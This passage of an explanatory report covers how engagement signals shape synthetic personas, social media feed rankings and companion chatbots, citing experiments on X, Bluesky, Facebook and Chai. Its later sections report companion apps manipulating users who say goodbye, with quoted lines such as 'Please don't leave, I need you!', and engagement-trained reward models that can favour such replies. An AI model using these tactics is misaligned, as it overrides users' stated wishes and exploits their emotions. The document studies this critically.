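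Foster fits Sam's description of the account that inspired him, although he did not name it. The newspaper also found AI-generated truckers and police officers who supported Trump, and hundreds of videos of Iranian women soldiers cheering on their country's armed forces, in which women may not serve in combat. Iranian patriots and Trump supporters have little in common politically, so it seems creators can use the same format for different audiences by changing only the persona's allegiance. This is another reason to doubt that Sam's liberal persona failed because of something peculiar to liberals.

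### Learning, ranking and survival

Operators learn by trial and error what their audiences like. Sam's captions are the clearest example, and Doublespeed promises to automate the process. But this learning doesn't fully explain a feed full of patriotic AI women. The platform's ranking also affects which posts people see, and most accounts that fail disappear before anyone writes about them. Sam describes three personas, and we know the name of only the one that succeeded.

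When failed accounts disappear, what people see can change even if no operator learns anything. Suppose 1,000 operators each launch an account and never alter it, and 100 of the accounts are political. If 5% of the political accounts and 1% of the others find an audience, and the rest disappear, 5 political accounts and 9 others remain. The political share has risen from 10% to about 36%.

Suppose another 1,000 operators each copy one of the accounts they can see, chosen at random. About 357 of the new accounts are political, and 18 of those succeed, along with 6 of the others. Political accounts now make up about 74% of the survivors. The accounts as a group have moved steadily toward politics, even though nobody has adjusted an account in response to its audience. The numbers are invented, but the steps match Sam's story, which began when he saw a successful account and copied it.

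The same example shows why the business looks easier than it is. In each round, 95% of the political accounts fail, and a newcomer scrolling through Instagram sees only the survivors. Sam said he had not come across an easier way to make money online, but Wired would be unlikely to contact someone who followed his method and reached 40 people.

The Facebook study has this limitation as well, because its sample required 50 pictures and so excluded any page that posted ten and gave up. Its 120 pages show what persistent operators were doing, but not whether AI-generated images improved a page's chance of growing. To find that out, a researcher would need to follow pages from the day they started, including those that failed to grow.

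Doublespeed can study this better than outside researchers because it can see its own failures. It runs hundreds of accounts, so it could post different versions at random and find out which differences matter. TikTok's ranking would still influence the results by deciding how many people saw each version.

Platform rules also affect which accounts last. OnlyFans, a subscription site that requires creators to be verified human adults, removed Foster's page, and her operator moved to Fanvue, which allows AI-generated models. Emily's account disappeared from Instagram while it was doing well. An account that lasts has pleased an audience and escaped removal, either because it follows the rules or because nobody has caught it. Doublespeed mentions both goals on its website, where it says each cloned video will be "unique enough to avoid suppression", so the variations serve partly to find out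 what people like and partly to keep the accounts running.

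## What feeds and likes reward: experiments on social media

Sam found that Emily Hart's most divisive captions drew the most engagement, but he had only one successful account to judge from. Researchers have studied the same pattern with thousands of ordinary users, mostly on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). In some experiments, they changed how a feed ranks posts and looked at what people then saw, felt and believed. In others, they studied the people who write the posts, who are a useful comparison for synthetic personas because they respond to the same likes and shares without any AI.

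### How a feed ranks posts

Engagement-based ranking scores each post by a weighted sum of the reactions that a particular user is likely to have to it. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter's formula in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including the chance that the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. In outline:

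score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The choice of weights can decide which post comes first. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking an angry political post and a 5% chance of replying, probably to object. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.11 and the political post 0.09, so the photo comes first. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the photo scores 0.20 and the political post 0.54. The political post comes first whenever a reply counts more than 1.5 times as much as a like. A platform can therefore promote angry posts without intending to, just by giving replies more weight.

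Platforms also test different formulas on random groups of users and look for the ones that keep people coming back. Audience reactions therefore tune the formula as well as the posts.

### Wanting something now and endorsing it later

Engagement-based ranking treats what people do as evidence of what they want, which economists call revealed preference. This evidence can mislead when people have inconsistent preferences, meaning that they want something in the moment but wouldn't endorse the choice later. Psychologists often distinguish between fast, intuitive thinking ("system 1") and slower deliberation ("system 2"). A formula trained on quick reactions, such as lingering on a video, may mostly learn what appeals to system 1.

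A feed can get users to read more posts and still leave them worse off. Suppose that reading a post takes time worth 2 points to the user. In feed A, each post is worth 3 points, and the user has an 80% chance of going on to another post after each one. On average the user reads 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts and gains 5 points overall. In feed B, each post is worth only 1 point, but the feed is harder to leave, so the chance of going on is 95%. The user reads an average of 20 posts, four times as many as in feed A, and loses 20 points overall.

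After reflecting, this user might stop opening the app. Return visits are therefore better evidence of value than the length of a visit, and Milli and colleagues describe a recommender system by Agarwal and colleagues that uses return visits for this reason. Inconsistent preferences might also explain why Facebook's ranking with fewer quality terms made users more active at first but less active later.

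Users may engage with angry posts because they deliberately followed angry accounts, so engagement alone doesn't show that a feed exploits their impulses. Studies of YouTube, for example, found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had thought that recommendations led them there step by step. To measure the ranking's effect, researchers have to compare the ranked feed with another that reflects the same choices about whom to follow.

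### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

Milli and colleagues made this comparison in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. For each political tweet, they also rated how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

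The researchers report differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet chosen by the ranking was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones.

| Difference from the chronological feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
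|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranking also showed people tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the opposing side. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead, they got similar results, so readers' own biases probably don't explain the pattern.

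Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets that the ranking chose, and those tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier. They liked its choices less only when the tweets were political. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranking than without it, so what people do and what they say they want differ most clearly for political tweets.

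The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Each rated only about twenty tweets, one by one, which isn't how people normally read a feed. The ranking can also affect the chronological feed. If users have learned to write what the ranking promotes, their tweets will be angrier in both feeds, and the comparison will understate the ranking's effect.

A larger sample of posts from X confirms that the ranking favors popular and political material. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts from both of X's feeds for several hundred users in the summer of 2023. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news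 organizations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, a larger difference than for liberal posts, which made up 33.0% and 32.0%.

Outside researchers usually can't see or control a platform's ranking formula. William Brady and his colleagues were able to write their own on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets others build feeds. They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the 2024 US election (Northwestern University, 2026). *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) reports that their engagement-based feed amplified moral, emotional and toxic posts and posts that favored the reader's own group. Because the researchers had built the feed, they knew that it optimized for engagement, whereas X's ranking might favor some posts for other reasons.

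The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of objectionable content or on every platform. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) gave a group of Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users saw less uncivil content on Facebook, as the work on Twitter would suggest. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the default ranking had evidently been limiting how much of it they saw.

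### From what people see to what they believe

The same experiment is the best-known evidence that feeds have little effect on political attitudes. Moving to a chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in users' polarization over a period of up to three months. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that political attitudes also didn't change in other experiments from the same collaboration with Meta, which showed people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources.

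All these experiments took something away from people who had used the platform for years. Gauthier and colleagues tested both adding and removing the algorithmic feed by randomly assigning 4,965 active X users to it or to the chronological feed for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before, so some switched to it, some switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had.

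Switching on the algorithm moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction.

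Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. If this had undone the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index should have moved back by about as much as switching it on had shifted it.

Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts that people follow. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these follows still affect what people see after they turn the algorithm off. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. This could explain the results from Facebook and Instagram,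 where long-standing users' lists of friends and pages might still have reflected the old ranking.

The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, so the asymmetry could instead be due to differences between them and other users. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the result, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and it was measured under X's 2023 ranking.

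Neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties, but a more targeted experiment did. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and changed where particular posts appeared in their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what people saw.

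After three ordinary days, the researchers moved these posts far down the feed for one group, which cut exposure by 91% for a week. In a parallel experiment, adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23%. Both experiments had control groups with unchanged feeds. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few probably guessed what answers the researchers hoped for.

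Two degrees is a small change on a 100-point scale, although Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The plausible range for the warming effect ran from almost nothing to about four degrees. The effects on emotion were clearer but shorter-lived. People shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but their emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment.

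The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the researchers changed different things and measured different outcomes. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after seeing a tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks later. Switching a whole feed to chronological order changes many kinds of content at once, some for the worse, so the effects may cancel out. Removing most of the hostile posts is a stronger and more specific change. Opinions about current events may also change more easily than party loyalty, which would fit Gauthier and colleagues' results.

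*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that the Bluesky experiment, too, produced no detectable change in how extreme people's positions on political issues were after eight weeks. But the engagement-based feed made people worse at judging social norms, meaning what other people generally think and do. For example, someone who sees mostly outrage may come to think that everyone else is furious, even if their own opinions stay the same.

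There is strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, but the evidence that it changes what they believe is mixed, and the effects are small. No experiment of this kind can measure what happens when a platform changes the feed for everyone, because the people who write posts would then adapt too.

### What likes teach the people who post

In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues found that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. Experiments with simulated feedback supported the idea that the feedback caused the increase. The researchers also found that people learn how much outrage is normal in their network, so some users may express more outrage by imitating others, even if their own posts get few likes.

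*Morality in the anthropocene*, a review of research on online morality, suggests why audiences might respond so readily to outrage. Compassion for victims and the urge to punish wrongdoers helped people live together in small groups, but the review argues that these instincts suit the internet poorly and are easy to exploit there.

Some outrage is justified, so a person who learns to speak up about a real injustice hasn't necessarily drifted. Twitter users thought less of the political tweets that the ranking chose, which suggests that some of what engagement rewards is drift. But Milli and colleagues did not track how individual authors changed.

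Likes also affect how often people post. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, took a model of how animals press levers for food and fitted it to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. In the model, people adjust how many likes they expect after each post, and they post again sooner if it got more than expected and later if it got fewer.

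The best waiting time balances the effort of posting in quick succession against the likes missed by waiting. In a simple version, let τ be the wait between posts, C the effort of posting and R the rate of likes the person has learned to expect. The penalty for effort is C/τ, the penalty for waiting is R × τ, and their sum is smallest when τ = √(C/R). If likes come in four times as fast, the best wait is half as long.

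The person does not need to do this calculation. After each post they only need to notice the surprise, which is the likes received minus the two costs, and adjust:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × surprise

With a learning rate of 0.1, getting 20 more likes than expected raises the expectation by 2. A high learning rate makes someone react strongly to the likes on their latest post, and at a rate near zero, likes barely affect them.

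The learning model described the timing of posts better than a model without learning for about 70% of the Instagram users. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of about eight hours, when their expected rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference ranged from 8% to 18%.

Popular people might post more often for reasons other than likes. To test this, Lindström and colleagues invited 176 people to post memes for 25 minutes on an imitation social network where the researchers controlled the likes. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each one got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. Likes therefore do affect behavior, though only modestly in this short experiment.

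Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, found that learning from likes only partly explains how people post. They compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at the same pace whatever the response. These models fitted the data better than Lindström and colleagues' model. The most frequent posters were more habitual and seemed less likely to slow down when a post got fewer likes than they expected.

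Both models describe when people post, not what they write, so they can't show that likes make anyone angrier. But they make Brady and colleagues' explanation more plausible, because they show that people adjust to likes in ordinary use. They also show some limits to how strongly human posters respond. People get tired, have habits, and may care about things other than likes.

Operators of synthetic personas have fewer of these limits. The Clueless can produce a month of Aitana's posts in a morning, and in the formula, less effort means a shorter wait. An automated system like Doublespeed's can drop a format as soon as its numbers fall, while a person might keep using it out of habit. If the same rewards push human authors toward outrage, a persona tuned on those rewards could shift toward it faster.

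Audiences don't always reward hostility, though. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Other studies, including a field experiment on toxic content by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, have found that hostility raises engagement. The results may depend on how researchers define hostility and which posts they compare hostile ones with.

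### Asking users what they want

The simplest alternative is to drop the predictions and show posts in chronological order. Platforms have a reason to resist this, since people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. On X, users who switched the algorithm off were only slightly less engaged, and the difference could have been due to chance. A chronological feed also ignores quality, which may be why people on Facebook and Instagram saw more untrustworthy content with one.

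Platforms could instead rank posts by stated preferences. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by taking the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten that person most wanted to see. These tweets expressed less anger, less partisanship and more happiness than Twitter's own selection.

But much of this improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The simulated feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own party, but about as much toward the opposing party as before. People who say they want less hostility may mean less hostility toward their own side, and a feed based on what they say they want could narrow the range of views they see.

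Changing how ties were broken was a partial solution. Many tweets tied in the ranking because participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no". When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility toward the other side and did not show people more tweets from their own side. The simulation had few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them. With a larger supply, people might have chosen civil posts by their opponents. A simulation also can't show whether people would have used Twitter less with this feed.

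In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, young adults arranged their own news feeds. These feeds contained about as much content from across the political divide as the feed that maximized engagement. This result may differ from the one for tweets because news articles are less likely to insult the reader's party. The participants said they wanted diverse perspectives and high-quality sources, although their engagement showed no preference for quality. Their feeds resembled the engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did, so engagement was a worse guide than chance to what they said they wanted.

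Part of the difficulty in learning what people want from a feed is how researchers ask them. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews with users about what they wanted to see. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline, the feed they would have had without the interview, 29% of the time, with the rest neutral. When people specified their preferences through a structured manual process, 33% preferred the result and 28% preferred the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. Interviews seem to bring out preferences that people can't easily set by hand.

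Another approach is to ask users about their general values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users filled in a survey, and the researchers used each user's answers as weights to reorder posts from that user's Twitter feed. This requires far fewer answers than rating individual posts. However, a person or a model has to decide which values each post expresses, and a model can make mistakes too.

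### Ranking for approval across political divides

Stated preferences can narrow a feed because each user answers only for themselves. Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans approve of one post, while 30% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the partisan post wins on average approval, 32% to 30%. If posts are ranked by each post's lower approval figure, the shared post wins, 30% to 4%. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review, proposed favoring content that is popular on both sides to reveal agreement where it exists.

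Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested several versions of this idea on real feeds. Their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to a control group or to one of five rankings:

- "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
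- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identity.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people wouldn't expect of them.
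- "Add News" inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied news sources, matched to the user's interests.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly toward their own party. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the researchers found no effect on empathy across party lines, support for political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

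Only two of the five rankings, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News", individually produced statistically significant reductions in polarization, and neither relied only on finding common ground. "Diverse Approval" was the closest to ranking by approval across the divide. Its estimated effect was also a reduction, but too small to distinguish from chance. The language model's prediction of what an average Republican or Democrat would value is also only a proxy for real approval. The differences among the five were small, so the experiment can't establish that promoting shared content fails or that demoting outrage is essential.

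The effect on engagement depended on the platform. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. The title of the researchers' summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, describes X better than the other two. The increase on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there, and that a platform can sometimes reduce hostility without losing users' attention. The exception was "Diverse Approval", which reduced time on X and made no significant difference on Facebook or Reddit.

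Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations overall. The decline was largest for "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and challenges to people's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced posts from accounts people followed. "Add News" reduced polarization but made the feed less enjoyable, so a single measure of user satisfaction may not identify the best feed.

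These effects are small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes, which increases the chance that one looks significant by accident. On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. It also didn't change the incentives of people who post. If a whole platform adopted one of these rankings, people who post for likes and operators of synthetic personas would have a reason to write differently.

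The Bluesky experiment also tested a "diversified extremity" feed. According to Northwestern University, its users saw less contentious content than users of the engagement-based feed and still reported a positive experience. Users of the chronological feed did too, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate design added.

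## Companion chatbots trained to keep people talking

Unlike a feed, which can only rank posts that somebody has already written, a companion chatbot writes each message for one person. Its operator can choose between possible replies during a conversation and soon see whether the person answers. Microsoft and the chatbot company Chai have both published detailed accounts of how they tuned their personas to hold long conversations and keep users coming back.

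### XiaoIce and the length of a session

In 2014, Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China, a chatbot whose persona was an 18-year-old girl with a sense of humor. Its designers had gone through the conversations of millions of people and marked as "desired" the people who did not swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most were young women, so the designers gave the persona a similar character. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team optimized XiaoIce for the average number of conversation turns per session, which reached 23.

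The team knew that this number could be misleading. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", but few people will want to talk to it again. Users may also come to trust a chatbot more when it keeps the conversation short, for example by quickly booking a concert ticket. The team therefore averaged the number over one to six months. It also counted active users, since the average alone would miss people who leave for good and have no more sessions to lower it.

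The longest conversation on record lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes, with 7,151 turns. Microsoft limited each session to 30 minutes "for the sake of the user's health", to make people take breaks. The designers had decided that beyond some point more conversation was bad for the user, a harm that their target of longer conversations could not measure.

### How Chai labelled and chose replies

Chai runs an app where people talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its researchers went further than Microsoft's by training a reward model directly on signs of engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, though the draft is missing a few results. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue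 data had made it bland.

The labels for the reward model came from what users did, so nobody had to be paid to judge replies. In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends another message after it. If the chatbot gives ten replies in a conversation, the first nine get a label of 1 and the last gets a 0. A stricter version requires at least two more messages from the user, so the last two replies get a 0. The stricter version worked better, but requiring four or eight more messages brought no further gain.

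These labels are often wrong about a single reply. If someone stops typing because their bus has arrived, the last reply gets a 0 even if it was good. This matters less over millions of conversations, because such interruptions follow good and bad replies alike. Other errors don't average out. When a user says goodnight, a kind and suitable answer will usually be the last message in the conversation, so the labels are systematically biased against such answers.

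The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and trained reward models on up to 24 million of them. Each reward model took the recent conversation and a possible reply, and estimated the probability that the reply would get a label of 1. Most of the reward models were versions of GPT-2, and the smallest had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot. Using ten times as many labels increased the gain in conversation length by 11.4 percentage points, while making the reward model ten times larger increased it by only 5 points. A company with many users therefore has an advantage that a competitor can't easily match with a bigger reward model.

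The live app used best-of-n selection, generating four candidate replies and sending the one that scored highest. This method can't move the replies very far from what the chatbot would have written anyway. Conversations were 6.9% longer with eight candidates than with four, and 13.6% longer with sixteen. But each doubling also doubled the computation, and users disliked waiting. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, so they stayed with four candidates.

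To test a reward model, they randomly assigned some users to the chatbot with or without it. They usually followed both groups for twelve hours and compared the average number of messages users sent per conversation. They tested the most promising reward models again on groups of at least 10,000 new users, and recorded how many were still using the app on the thirtieth day.

The average conversation length excluded conversations of more than 100 messages. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The cutoff makes statistical sense because a few enormous conversations could distort an average, but the main measure therefore leaves out the heaviest use, where one would first look for harm.

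### When two signals disagree

Chai users can press a button to replace a reply they dislike with another. Irvine and colleagues used this as a second signal and compared three reward models over thirty days. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, one whether the user would keep the reply, and one whether both would happen. The table shows the change with each model compared with using no reward model.

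| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a replacement | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a replacement | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying retention rates. If 10 of every 100 new users had stayed for thirty days without a reward model, a 30.3% increase would mean about 13 stayed with one.

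Training on continued conversation gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. One possible reason is that people also keep typing when a reply annoys or puzzles them. Suppose the chatbot has three possible replies:

- The first breaks off just before revealing a secret. 95% of users would answer it, but 15% would ask for a replacement.
- The second is warm and specific. 90% would answer it and 3% would ask for a replacement.
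- The third neatly wraps up the topic. 80% would answer it and 1% would ask for a replacement.

A reward model that predicts only whether the user will answer scores the first reply highest, and one that predicts only whether the user will ask for a replacement scores the third highest. If the two reactions are independent, the chance that the user answers and doesn't ask for a replacement is 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 for the first reply, 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.87 for the second and 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.79 for the third. A reward model that predicts both reactions therefore scores the second reply highest. The numbers are invented, but they show how a combined target can favor a reply that would not score highest on either signal alone.

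Chai's usual procedure could have hidden the disagreement. Chai normally ran the thirty-day test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. The model trained on replacements lengthened conversations by just 3.6%, so Chai would probably have dropped it before the test, even though it kept about twice as many extra users as the one trained on continuation. A company that screens its ideas with a quick proxy may never find out that the proxy is wrong, because it doesn't test the ideas the proxy rejects.

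The results don't explain why the second signal worked better. All three reward models cut requests for replacements by about 8%, so fewer unwanted replies can't account for the differences in retention. The differences themselves are also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers give each retention figure a margin of about 4.5 points. If that margin is one standard error, the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice its standard error, and the gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be due to chance.

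### Star ratings, and what Chai left unmeasured

Chai also asked users directly for their opinion of 5% of replies, on a scale of one to four stars. Of these ratings, 84.3% were four stars and only 1.6% were one star. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, so it may have had no effect. Conversations lengthened by 9.8% when the model was trained to predict ratings of at least three stars, and by 8.7% with at least two.

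Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones. When most replies get the top rating of four stars, that rating can't be used to tell a good reply from a very good one. The choice between three and four stars may also depend more on the user than on the reply, since some people give four stars to anything acceptable. A low rating is rarer and probably means that something went wrong.

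But the researchers judged the star ratings only by conversation length. They did not report how reward models trained on them affected retention, where the replacement signal did unexpectedly well. Training on ratings might also have improved something the company was not tracking.

The company did not measure whether longer conversations left people happier, lonelier or short of sleep, or whether the chosen replies were true. The paper also does not describe how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones. They may have been funnier or more attentive, or they may have been more flattering, been more sexual or made it harder to end the conversation. The experiment shows that a company can use its audience's reactions to make a chatbot more engaging, but we can't tell how much of the gain was drift without knowing what the replies said.

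The researchers also planned to use new conversations to fine-tune the chatbot and the reward model in turn, which they called a "data fly-wheel". Each round would start from a chatbot that earlier reactions had already changed.

### What happens when a user says goodbye

Goodbyes are a useful place to look for drift because the user has just said what they want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) summarizes an audit and a series of experiments on how companion apps respond to them. In the audit, the researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each of six apps. They simulated the users by having OpenAI's GPT-4o write four messages to the companion, then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now."

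Two of the researchers read the replies for emotional manipulation and found it in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a mental health and wellness app. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish included, it would be 31%.

The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the companion would suffer if abandoned, and another fifth pressed the user to answer a question. Others hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye. The apps used these tactics after only a few messages from a new user, so they can't have learned them from that person's reactions.

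To see whether such replies work, the researchers built a companion chatbot called "Jessie" and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. When a participant said goodbye, Jessie gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones based on the audit. The participant could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

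| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

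Every manipulative farewell kept people talking longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) puts the largest increase in engagement at 14-fold. This figure exaggerates the effect because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply kept them for about 80 extra seconds.

Participants' questionnaire answers linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not significantly to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters, the participant said again that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were answering out of politeness. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight in the evening.

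The promise of one more thing was the most effective tactic, and it did not significantly increase people's intention to quit the app, criticize it to others or see the company punished. The openly needy and coercive farewells increased all three. Complaints and cancellations might therefore push a company to drop the crudest tactics but keep the one that relies on curiosity. De Freitas reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to stay out of curiosity, which gives some protection, but only to people who notice the manipulation.

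In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. The hook therefore works without attachment to the companion, but the experiments provide little evidence about people who are attached. The participants had never talked to Jessie before and were being paid, so some may have answered because they thought it was part of the job. A person who has talked to the same companion for a year might feel more guilt, or might have learned to ignore the pleading.

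### Where the farewells come from

Training on continued conversation could plausibly teach chatbots to keep users from leaving, but the two studies together don't establish that companies' chatbots learned to do so this way. Chai's labels penalize a simple good night, but if the chatbot says it has one more thing to tell the user and the user asks what it is, the reply can get a 1. A reply that provoked two messages of protest would also be rewarded. A reward model that learned these labels well would tend to select manipulative farewells if the chatbot produced any.

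The audit can't show that companies trained the apps to keep people talking, because it recorded what six apps did and had no information about how they were trained. The researchers list engagement training, developers' written instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes of the behavior. They don't know whether the designers are aware of it.

Clingy lines may also have other causes. Language models learn from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay, so a chatbot playing a devoted girlfriend may produce such lines without having been rewarded for them. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked characters at random from the popular ones on the screen. If clingy characters attract more users, they would be overrepresented in that sample even if nobody had trained a model on engagement. The audience would still have selected for clinginess,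 much as it selected for patriotic AI women on Instagram.

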